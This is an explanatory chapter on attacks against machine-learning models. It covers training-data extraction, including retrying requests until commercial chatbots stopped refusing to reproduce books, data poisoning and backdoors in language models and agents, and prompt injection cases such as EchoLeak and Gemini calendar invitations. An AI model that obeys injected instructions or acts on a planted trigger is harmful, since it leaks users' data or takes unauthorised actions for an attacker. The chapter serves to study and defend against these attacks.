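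Rules of grammar can't help a model predict which digits make up a random number. Suppose an email in the training text contains a nine-digit account number, and the model predicts one digit at a time. If it has learned only that digits come next, it gives each correct digit a probability of 0.1, and its error on the number is 9 × −ln(0.1), or 20.7. If the weights store the number well enough to give each correct digit a probability of 0.9, the error falls to 0.95. Each time training reaches this email, the gradient therefore pushes the weights towards storing the number.

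In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed that a small network of about 600,000 weights can repeat private text from its training data. They added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 MB of financial news and trained the network to predict the next character. Given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the network supplied the rest. The network was too small to store all the news, which takes up 1.7 MB even when compressed. The team compressed a similar network's weights to about 0.6 MB and could still recover a planted number.

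Too much training didn't cause the memorisation either. The team stopped training when the error on unseen text stopped falling, as engineers usually do. In one experiment, memorisation peaked at exactly that point.

### Planted secrets and Smart Compose

To measure memorisation, the team planted random secrets in the training text and checked how highly the trained network ranked them among all the secrets it might have seen. They called the measure exposure:

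exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted secret).

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is 29.9 bits. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits. A network that has learned nothing about the number would typically rank it near the middle, which gives an exposure of about 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

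In one test, the team planted "The random number is 281265017" in the training text and had the network score all billion possible nine-digit numbers. The planted number ranked first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

A network can rank a complete number as the most likely one without ever producing it by accident. The network here rated 0 as the most likely first digit, so a user who kept accepting its top suggestion would have got the first digit wrong. An attacker who can see the probabilities can instead keep extending whichever partial number is most likely. This method found a planted number with about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. The team also tried it on networks trained on Enron employees' emails, which a US regulator had published, and recovered three of the ten social security and credit card numbers it looked for.

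Google's Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails, was a more important test. Google had trained it on millions of users' emails, so one person's secret could in principle be suggested to someone else. The team planted phrases of five or seven random words, some once and some up to 10,000 times, and trained the full model on a billion sequences of words. Phrases planted once had negligible exposure. Those planted 10,000 times reached about 10 bits, ranking them in the top thousandth of possible phrases. With three unknown words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are 8 trillion possible phrases, so nearly 8 billion would still rank higher.

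Carlini and colleagues concluded that nobody could extract such phrases from Smart Compose, and described limits on what the model learned from any small group of users. Two of the five researchers worked at Google, so the company was partly testing its own product. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses the team's measure, applying it to planted codes because it can detect slight memorisation that never shows up in a model's replies.

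### Finding unknown text in GPT-2

A secret is easier to find when its format is known. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues searched GPT-2 for training passages they knew nothing about beforehand. OpenAI had trained the model on 40 GB of text from web pages.

The team first used GPT-2 to generate 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. A third had no prompt, a third started with unusually random choices of tokens, and the rest continued a few words taken from other web pages. The team then had to work out which samples were memorised. The probability GPT-2 assigned to a sample was a poor guide, because it was also high for dull text such as "I love you" repeated many times.

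One solution was to compare GPT-2 with an ordinary file compressor, which handles repetition well but isn't trained on web text. Suppose two samples are equally predictable to GPT-2, at 60 bits each. The compressor needs 100 bits for the sample that repeats "I love you" and 1,500 for the one that gives somebody's contact details. The ratios of GPT-2's bits to the compressor's are 0.6 and 0.04, and the much lower ratio means the contact details were probably in GPT-2's training data. Among samples generated without a prompt, 59 of the 100 that the team picked with the compressor were memorised, compared with 9 of the 100 that it picked by GPT-2's confidence alone.

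The researchers searched the web for exact matches to 1,800 samples, and OpenAI checked the samples against the training data. These checks confirmed that 604 were memorised. Most were harmless, such as news headlines, error logs and software licences, but 16 contained private individuals' contact details. One gave a person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number. All the training text had been public, which limited the harm. Still, that person had shared the details as a contact for a software project, not for a language model to repeat elsewhere. Some of the other memorised text had since disappeared from the web.

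Larger models memorised more, and repeated text was more likely to be memorised. One page in the training data contained certain web addresses many times. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, reproduced every address the team tested that appeared at least 33 times. A version with 345 million weights reproduced about half of the addresses, and the smallest version reproduced none unless the team supplied part of the address.

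Ranking the samples was a form of membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a text tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Extraction, by contrast, gives the attacker text they didn't have. Membership alone can still reveal something private, such as a diagnosis if the model was trained only on letters from cancer patients and someone's letter was among them. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest such attacks on models with up to a billion weights. It worked, but in practical settings it ranked a random training text above a random text from outside the training data less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

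### What ChatGPT's training had hidden

ChatGPT seemed much less likely than GPT-2 to repeat its training text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues first gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, random snippets of text to continue. Only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to passages copied from known web text. The figure was 0.85% for a related model with less chat training.

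The team then found that simply asking the model for very repetitive output could make it lose its conversational style. It then produced mostly nonsense, but also some training text. With $200 of queries, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

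OpenAI had not published its training data, so the team assembled 9 TB of web text from four public collections and searched it for matches. A passage counted as a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens (about 38 words) were identical. Apart from direct quotations, articles too new to be in the collections never matched them for more than 25 tokens. The search missed many matches. Of 494 outputs, the team found 150 by searching the web by hand, but only 70 were in the collections.

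The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. They thanked OpenAI for working with them on a fix. The attack did not work on any of the other companies' commercial models they tried.

Companies turn a text predictor into a chatbot with further training, often called alignment, which teaches it to answer questions helpfully and decline some requests. A chatbot that receives half a paragraph tends to reply to it instead of continuing it, so the usual test for memorisation fails. Nasr's team took the 1,000 longest training passages that ChatGPT had already revealed, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. The model completed only 3.5% correctly, so the test missed most of the text it was known to have memorised. The related model with less chat training completed 75%.

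The passages were evidently still in the weights. Nasr and colleagues suggest that alignment changes how the model responds but is too short, compared with the original training, to overwrite much of what the model has stored. They suspect that the repetition acted like the marker that separates documents during training, after which a model starts a new text.

### Whole books from commercial models

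Books are useful for testing newer models because researchers can compare the output with the original. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team tried random variations of the request until one worked.

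The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Variations tried | Cost of continuing | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 | 821 words |

The shares include only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. As a control, the team tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. None of the models could continue even its opening.

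The books were unusually favourable for extraction because the team had mostly chosen ones that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised. Even so, most of the tests recovered 10% or less. The settings also differed between models, so the table doesn't show which model memorised the most. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, so its 4.0% partly measures how often it refused.

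Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to the four companies on 9 September, and all but xAI, the maker of Grok, acknowledged the report. Three months later, the method still worked on some of the systems.

Other researchers have used fine-tuning, which is further training on extra examples, to undo the effects of alignment. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Nasr's team added such an attack in 2025. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuned GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models all scored more than five times the baseline on one measure of how much of the novel *Gone Girl* they reproduced.

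### How much is recoverable

Most training text cannot be recovered. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and an attacker may recover only some of those. Nasr's team generated several hundred billion tokens from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, and recovered only about 36% of a set of passages that the model was known to have memorised.

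Some claims of extraction are also exaggerated. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) criticises studies that count phrases short enough to guess or use prompts that reveal the answer. It recommends running the same test on comparable text that the model never saw, much as Ahmed's team did with the new novel.

But even 0.1% of a trillion-token training set is a billion tokens, or about 760 million words. An average is also a poor guide to the risk for any one secret, since a phone number repeated many times on a single page is at much greater risk than one that appears once. And a failed attempt to extract a passage is weak evidence that it is safe, as ChatGPT's 3.5% showed.

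The better reason for reassurance is that the attackers of GPT-2 and ChatGPT could not ask for a particular person's details and had to take whatever came out. Book extraction is targeted, but the attacker needs the opening of the text, and buying a novel is easier than spending $120 to extract it. The danger is greater with models trained on private mail or company records, because an attacker may know how a sensitive sentence begins and have no legitimate way to get the rest.

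### Three defences and their costs

Removing duplicate documents from the training text has not stopped memorisation, although it should help because models memorise repeated text more readily. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's data, but that left the web addresses repeated within a single page. Nasr's team compared two versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and found that the one trained without duplicate documents produced slightly more memorised text, at 0.596% of its output compared with 0.548%. Searching for repeated passages instead of whole documents takes much more computing. Just looking up model outputs in 9 TB of text required a 45 TB index and three weeks on one large machine. Even a perfect search would leave one copy of every secret in the data, and the small network in *The Secret Sharer* memorised a number that appeared only once.

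A company can also filter the model's output to block passages that match protected text. This is cheaper than retraining, but a strict filter also blocks legitimate quotations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had such a filter and sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about copyrighted material. Ahmed's team mostly avoided this by changing the settings and the wording of the request. Asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet for shorter replies was enough to prevent refusals. A filter on the company's server also has no effect if somebody has copied the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

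Differential privacy limits what the model can learn from any one record in the first place. Let A be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose ε is 1 and a model trained without your email has a 1% chance of revealing a certain sentence. Adding your email can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, plus δ. To enforce this limit, the training program caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients, so that no single example can influence the weights much.

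Carlini and colleagues tested this on their small network with one planted number:

| ε | Error on unseen text | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

(The top figure exceeds 29.9 because the team estimated exposure from a fitted curve.) With an ε of 0.65, the planted number was barely more likely than any other, but the error on unseen text was 44% higher. An ε of a billion cut exposure to 2.8 and raised the error by only 8%, although it gives no privacy guarantee. A company might reasonably accept that, but it would be relying on a test with one planted number instead of a proof. Training was also 10 to 100 times slower.

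Differential privacy now works for larger models. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was then the largest language model with public weights to use it from the start of training. Its makers detected no memorisation in the model, but acknowledged that it was still less useful than models trained without differential privacy.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each web page is one record, a phone number that appears on 20 pages is in 20 records, and the factor e^ε grows to e^(20ε). When ε is 1, that is about 485 million, which is far too large to protect the phone number. A company training on email can treat all of one user's messages as a single record, but text collected from the web rarely shows which pages concern the same person.

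## Tampering with training data

An attacker who can change a network's training data can use training to introduce a weakness instead of having to find one. The easiest targets are products that keep learning from their users.

### Lessons from users

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a young American woman. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*). Within hours, Tay was posting racist messages. Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the "offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). He blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability.

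Some of those posts involved no learning at all. Tay would repeat a message if a user asked it to, and a program with fixed weights can do that too. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as first parroting users and later producing offensive posts of its own. The later posts suggest that Tay had picked something up, but it may only have been matching the tone of the conversation it was in. Tay is therefore weaker evidence of poisoning than its reputation suggests. (Later assistants can also pick up false entries in a stored memory without any change to their weights.)

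There is clearer evidence from Gmail, whose spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as "not spam". Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning*, a post about Google's defences against abuse, that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly marked huge amounts of spam as "not spam". They were trying to change the filter itself, whereas adding innocent words to a message gets that one message past it. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

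The naive Bayes filter described earlier shows how this could work. Suppose it learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 wanted ones. "Free" appeared in 200 of the spam messages and 20 of the wanted ones, and "pills" appeared in 50 spam messages and 1 wanted one. A message with both words scored 6.21, far above the blocking threshold of 1.70. Spammers now send 40 messages with both words to their own accounts and mark them all as "not spam". After retraining, "free" appears in 60 of 1,040 wanted messages and "pills" in 41. The same message now scores only 1.44 and gets through, even though the false reports make up only 2% of the training data.

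Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user or internet address can contribute to training. In the example, a limit of one report per account would force the spammers to use 40 accounts, which they could buy on the black market. He also recommends running each new filter alongside the old one on the same mail, and releasing the new one only if it correctly sorts a fixed set of known messages. He doesn't say whether any of the four attempts affected the filter.

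Poisoning can also make a filter block too much. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A more focused version of the attack stopped the victim from receiving particular messages.

### How a backdoor gets into a network

Users will eventually notice a filter that lets through too much spam. A backdoor is harder to notice because the network works normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how someone training a network for a customer could plant a backdoor in it.

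The researchers began with handwritten digits. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner, where ordinary digits are always dark. They copy some of the training pictures, add the trigger to the copies and change the labels, for example from 3 to 4. Then they train the network in the usual way on the originals and copies together. Apart from the bright pixels, a copy looks the same as the original 3, so the network can reduce its error on the copies only by detecting those pixels. Gradient descent therefore moves the weights towards detecting them, and the attacker doesn't have to change the network's design.

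The resulting network misread 0.48% of ordinary digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without tampering. The tampered network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of digits that carried the trigger.

A single unit can show why an ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor. Suppose the unit calculates the probability that a sign is a stop sign from two inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first input is whether the sign is a red octagon (weight 8), and the second is whether it has a yellow square on it (weight −8). The constant is −4.

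| Sign | Sum | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Red octagon | 8 − 4 = 4 | 98.2% |
| Another shape | −4 | 1.8% |
| Red octagon with a yellow square | 8 − 8 − 4 = −4 | 1.8% |

If none of the test pictures contains a yellow square, the second input is always 0, so its weight of −8 never affects the test score. To find the backdoor by testing, the customer would have to guess the trigger, which could be almost any mark. Reading the weights doesn't help much either, because in a real network no weight is labelled "yellow square".

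Gu and his co-authors then trained a detector on 8,612 pictures of American road signs, using a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. They wanted the detector to classify stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
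| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

With the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. This drop wasn't visible in the averages, but a customer who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious. The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near its office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. The test used only one photograph and no car, but the note was much simpler than Eykholt's stickers, whose pattern a program had to compute. An ordinary note worked because the network had learned to respond to it.

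A backdoor can survive in a weaker form, and cause extra mistakes, even after someone retrains a downloaded network's last layers for a new task. The team retrained only the last layers of the American network, using nothing but clean pictures, to recognise five classes of Swedish sign. The new network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that had never had a backdoor.

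An attacker could strengthen the trigger's effect before the network is retrained. The team found the units in the original network that responded to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20. After retraining, accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3%.

### Buying part of a dataset

The attacker in *BadNets* controls the training, but an outsider has to get altered material into someone else's training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two dependable ways to do this.

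The first depends on how users get large picture collections. LAION-400M lists the web addresses of about 400 million pictures, with a caption for each. Users have to download the pictures from the original websites. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, somebody else can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address, while the caption in the list stays the same.

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.05% of it, or at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of faces. At least 0.10% of COYO-700M was available for $1,000 even on the day of its release, because compiling the list had taken nearly a year and some of the domains on it had already expired.

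To find out whether people still downloaded these collections, the team bought six domains from each of ten collections and recorded the requests. It counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned, but returned only error messages. To test the effect of poisoning, it replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. A network trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker intended in 60% of cases.

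The second method targets Wikipedia, which many developers use as training text. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on a snapshot of the encyclopedia. If a malicious edit is on a page when the snapshot program copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. The program started on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a predictable order at a steady speed. If it reached an article 5 hours and 10 minutes after starting one snapshot, it would probably take about as long in the next. Most of the team's predictions of when an article would be copied were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

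An attacker has to edit a Wikipedia article before it is copied, but late enough that nobody corrects the edit first. About 32% of corrections came more than an hour after the edit, and Carlini and colleagues used figures like this to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits themselves, and said that limits on mass editing would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison.

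The team told the maintainers of the ten collections, and six added a cryptographic hash of each picture. Downloaders can now discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. This stops the attack but also discards many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures originally in one collection, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, often presumably because a website had resized or compressed them. A perceptual hash would still match after such changes, but an attacker could deliberately make a different picture with the same hash, as researchers did with Apple's NeuralHash.

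For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day to allow time for corrections. Wikimedia acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report a change. Three large collections published after the paper's first release still had no hashes.

The team also looked for signs that somebody had already used the domain attack. It searched two collections for websites that had changed both their owner and their pictures. It found only a company that buys lapsed domains and was showing advertisements.

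### Why 250 documents can be enough

The difficulty of poisoning a model depends on how much poisoned text an attacker needs as well as how they insert it. In earlier experiments on language models, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, often 0.1%. Under this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they usually train on more text, so the attacker would need to supply more of it.

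Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make a model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

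The team measured gibberish by its perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that each token is as hard to predict as a choice between 20 equally likely ones. The team considered an increase of 50 after the trigger a successful attack. The increase was more than 200 in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares those 250 documents with the number of the same length that an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the training text.

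| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

In the experiment, poisoning the largest model took the same number of documents as poisoning the smallest. If an attack needed to control 0.1% of the training data, it would have taken about 22 times as many. A likely reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. A larger training set may even help the attacker, since it draws on more websites where they could place their documents.

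The figure of 250 comes from tests of one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion weights, and Anthropic limits the claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". When the team fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

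An attacker also has to write more than 250 documents, because most will never reach the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses for text posted in public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

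0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, getting 250 documents into the training set would require trying about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,300 would have comments. Graf's team considers this feasible for automated software. The team posted nothing on real websites, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

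Souly's team tested for the gibberish backdoor right after the models' main training. The further training that turns a model into an assistant might remove it. The team wrote that they had not tested whether the backdoor survives realistic training of this kind, and that earlier findings were inconclusive. When they trained one model with a different backdoor on more clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

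In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues published a more direct test, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch and turned each into an agent that types commands on a computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training, to make the agents download and run an attacker's program. The later stages used clean example answers, clean preferences between answers, and rewards for completing tasks.

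The backdoor survived all three later stages. One trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could occur on that company's computers without the attacker's help. With this trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. Another trigger was an unusual string of characters that the attacker had to place in text the agent would read. With that trigger, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. Without a trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tests.

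Those success rates are the share of prompts for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. A rate of 92.7% is possible even if each try works only about 8% of the time, because 1 − 0.92³² is about 0.93. An 8% chance is still serious for an agent that handles thousands of requests. The main tests also used far more poisoned data than Souly's, at 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million. But the largest model still produced the command at least occasionally when the share was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents.

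Other results from 2026 show that later training can remove much of the effect. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, the attacker planted a backdoor in coding agents after their main training. Clean fine-tuning then reduced its success rate from 100% to 40% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 49% in one with 3 billion. A backdoor designed to persist still had success rates of 80% and 74% in the same models. Graf's team planted a general preference for one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the larger ones kept less than 15%.

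Larger models kept more of the planted behaviour in Hu's experiment but less in Graf's, possibly because the planted behaviours were different. Clean training includes many ordinary questions, which can correct a general bias, but it rarely includes an attacker's trigger, so it would do little to change the planted response. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. All these models are small by current standards, and none of the studies planted a backdoor in a commercial assistant through its public training data.

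### Altered models on sharing sites

Instead of poisoning someone else's training data, an attacker can upload a finished model to a public site such as Hugging Face and wait for people to download it. Some model files can contain program code that runs as soon as somebody opens them. Such code is ordinary malware, and the network in the file may work perfectly. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports a search of more than 705,000 models on Hugging Face that found 91 malicious ones, including some that stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Sites can scan for such code, although *ShadowPickle* (2026) describes ways to evade the scanners. A file format that stores only numbers prevents this attack but not a backdoor in the weights, which are also numbers. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a file since its maker released it, but the maker may have planted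 the backdoor. The 91 models show that criminals have hidden malicious code in model files, but a search for such code would not find backdoors in the weights, so it reveals little about how common those are.

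## Assistants that follow instructions hidden in email and web pages

An attacker may be able to compromise an assistant that reads somebody's inbox just by sending an email containing instructions, without poisoning the assistant's training data or altering its weights. This weakness, called prompt injection, also caused a driving model to follow instructions on printed signs.

### One stream of text

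When a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's mail, the program around the language model joins the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the user's request and the emails into one long text. The model predicts the next token from all of that text, so a stranger's email can affect the prediction just as the user's request can.

Companies put markers between the parts of a model's input and train the model to give outside material less authority. This makes the model less likely to obey instructions in an email, but no rule in the program prevents it from doing so. The markers are tokens like any others, and the model's response to them depends on its weights, which can give the wrong result on unusual input. Ignoring every instruction in an email would be impractical, because people often want an assistant to do what an email asks, such as replying with three possible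 dates for a meeting.

Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no separate input for text that it should only read.

The programmer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 because of this resemblance. In the early examples, the attacker was the person typing. They could make a program built on GPT-3 abandon its task or reveal its hidden instructions, but this mostly affected their own session.

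Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that a chatbot's user could be the victim of an attack rather than the attacker. They called the attack indirect prompt injection, because the attacker places instructions in material that the model will later retrieve. One of their targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which used GPT-4. Its sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the open web page, and it followed instructions on the page that a human reader couldn't see. They compared giving a model untrusted text to running an untrusted program. They also warned that injected instructions could spread from one email assistant to another, or persist in an assistant's memory. The demonstrations were individual examples, so they don't establish how often the attacks would work.

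### EchoLeak, from an email to a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and their company's files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could use it to steal confidential information by sending an employee one email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, only to use Copilot as usual. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's report.

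| Stage | Intended protection | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier looks for instructions aimed at Copilot | The classifier passed the email as ordinary business mail |
| The employee asks Copilot a question | None that kept outsiders' text apart from company files | Copilot's software put the email and internal documents in the same text |
| Copilot writes its answer | A filter removes links to outside websites | The filter missed a link that contained confidential data |
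| The answer appears on the screen | The browser loads images only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft service passed the request on to the attacker's server |

A link can carry stolen data because a web address can contain almost any text. If a browser requests an image from an address that ends with the name of a secret project, the server receives the name, even if it has no image to send back. Chat windows load images automatically, so the data was sent as soon as the answer appeared. The employee would have seen at most a broken image, and Copilot's answer didn't mention the email.

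The basic failure was that the assistant combined the outsider's email with company files. A better classifier might have blocked this email, and a better link filter might have stopped the data from leaving, but both would still have had to recognise every variation an attacker could think of.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and disclosed it on 11 June, saying that customers didn't need to do anything and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to actually steal data from a product in use. But researchers carried out the attack, and no customer is known to have lost anything. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's answers, though Copilot may then overlook a customer's email that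 the employee needs.

### A calendar invitation that opens the windows

Google's Gemini assistant can control more than documents. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) reports tests of 14 scenarios in which an outsider attacked a Gemini user by sending a calendar invitation, an email or a shared file. In most of them, the user asked Gemini about upcoming meetings, and Gemini read an invitation whose title contained the attacker's instructions.

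In Gemini, a coordinating model called on specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home appliances. The calendar agent couldn't call the home agent directly, but it passed its output back to the coordinating model, which could call both. Instructions in a meeting title could therefore reach the coordinating model and make it use the home agent to control the windows of the user's flat.

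The team rated each scenario by likely harm and how easy it would be to carry out. It then estimated the risk again, assuming Google had added a set of defences.

| What the attacker could do | Risk | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Stream video of the user, open the windows, steal emails, spread a worm through email | Critical | Medium |
| Steal details of meetings, direct the user to a fake website | Very high | Medium |
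| Make Gemini abusive, switch on the boiler, control the lights, find the user's location | High | Low |
| Send spam, delete calendar events, download a file to the phone | Medium | Very low |
| Spread disinformation | Low | Very low |

The paper says that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, although ten of 14 is 71%. Its text describes the worm as something attackers could build from the email theft. For disinformation, it relies on someone else's earlier demonstration.

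To rate likelihood, the team averaged six scores from 0 to 3, which measure how easy an attack is rather than how often criminals try it. The typical attack got 3 for needing only a laptop, 2 for needing a competent programmer, 3 for working at any time, 2 for needing the victim's email address, 3 for taking less than a day to prepare, and 2 for relying on something users often do. The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely".

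The team assumed, without measuring it, that future attackers facing the defences would need much more skill, equipment, inside knowledge and time, so it gave scores of 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2. These average 1.17, just below the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If any one score were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, and the team's scale would rate the most harmful attacks as high risk instead of medium.

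The team told Google in February 2025 and ran the attacks only on its own accounts. Google responded by requiring confirmation for more of the sensitive actions, checking links more strictly and improving its detection of injected instructions. In a statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the team had sent it videos of them.

### Browsers that use the owner's accounts

Ordinary browsers keep websites apart, so a page on one site can't read the user's mail on another. An AI browser has an assistant that can read any open page and click buttons in any account the user has logged in to. aicentral's *Open Sesame!* points out that this removes the separation by design.

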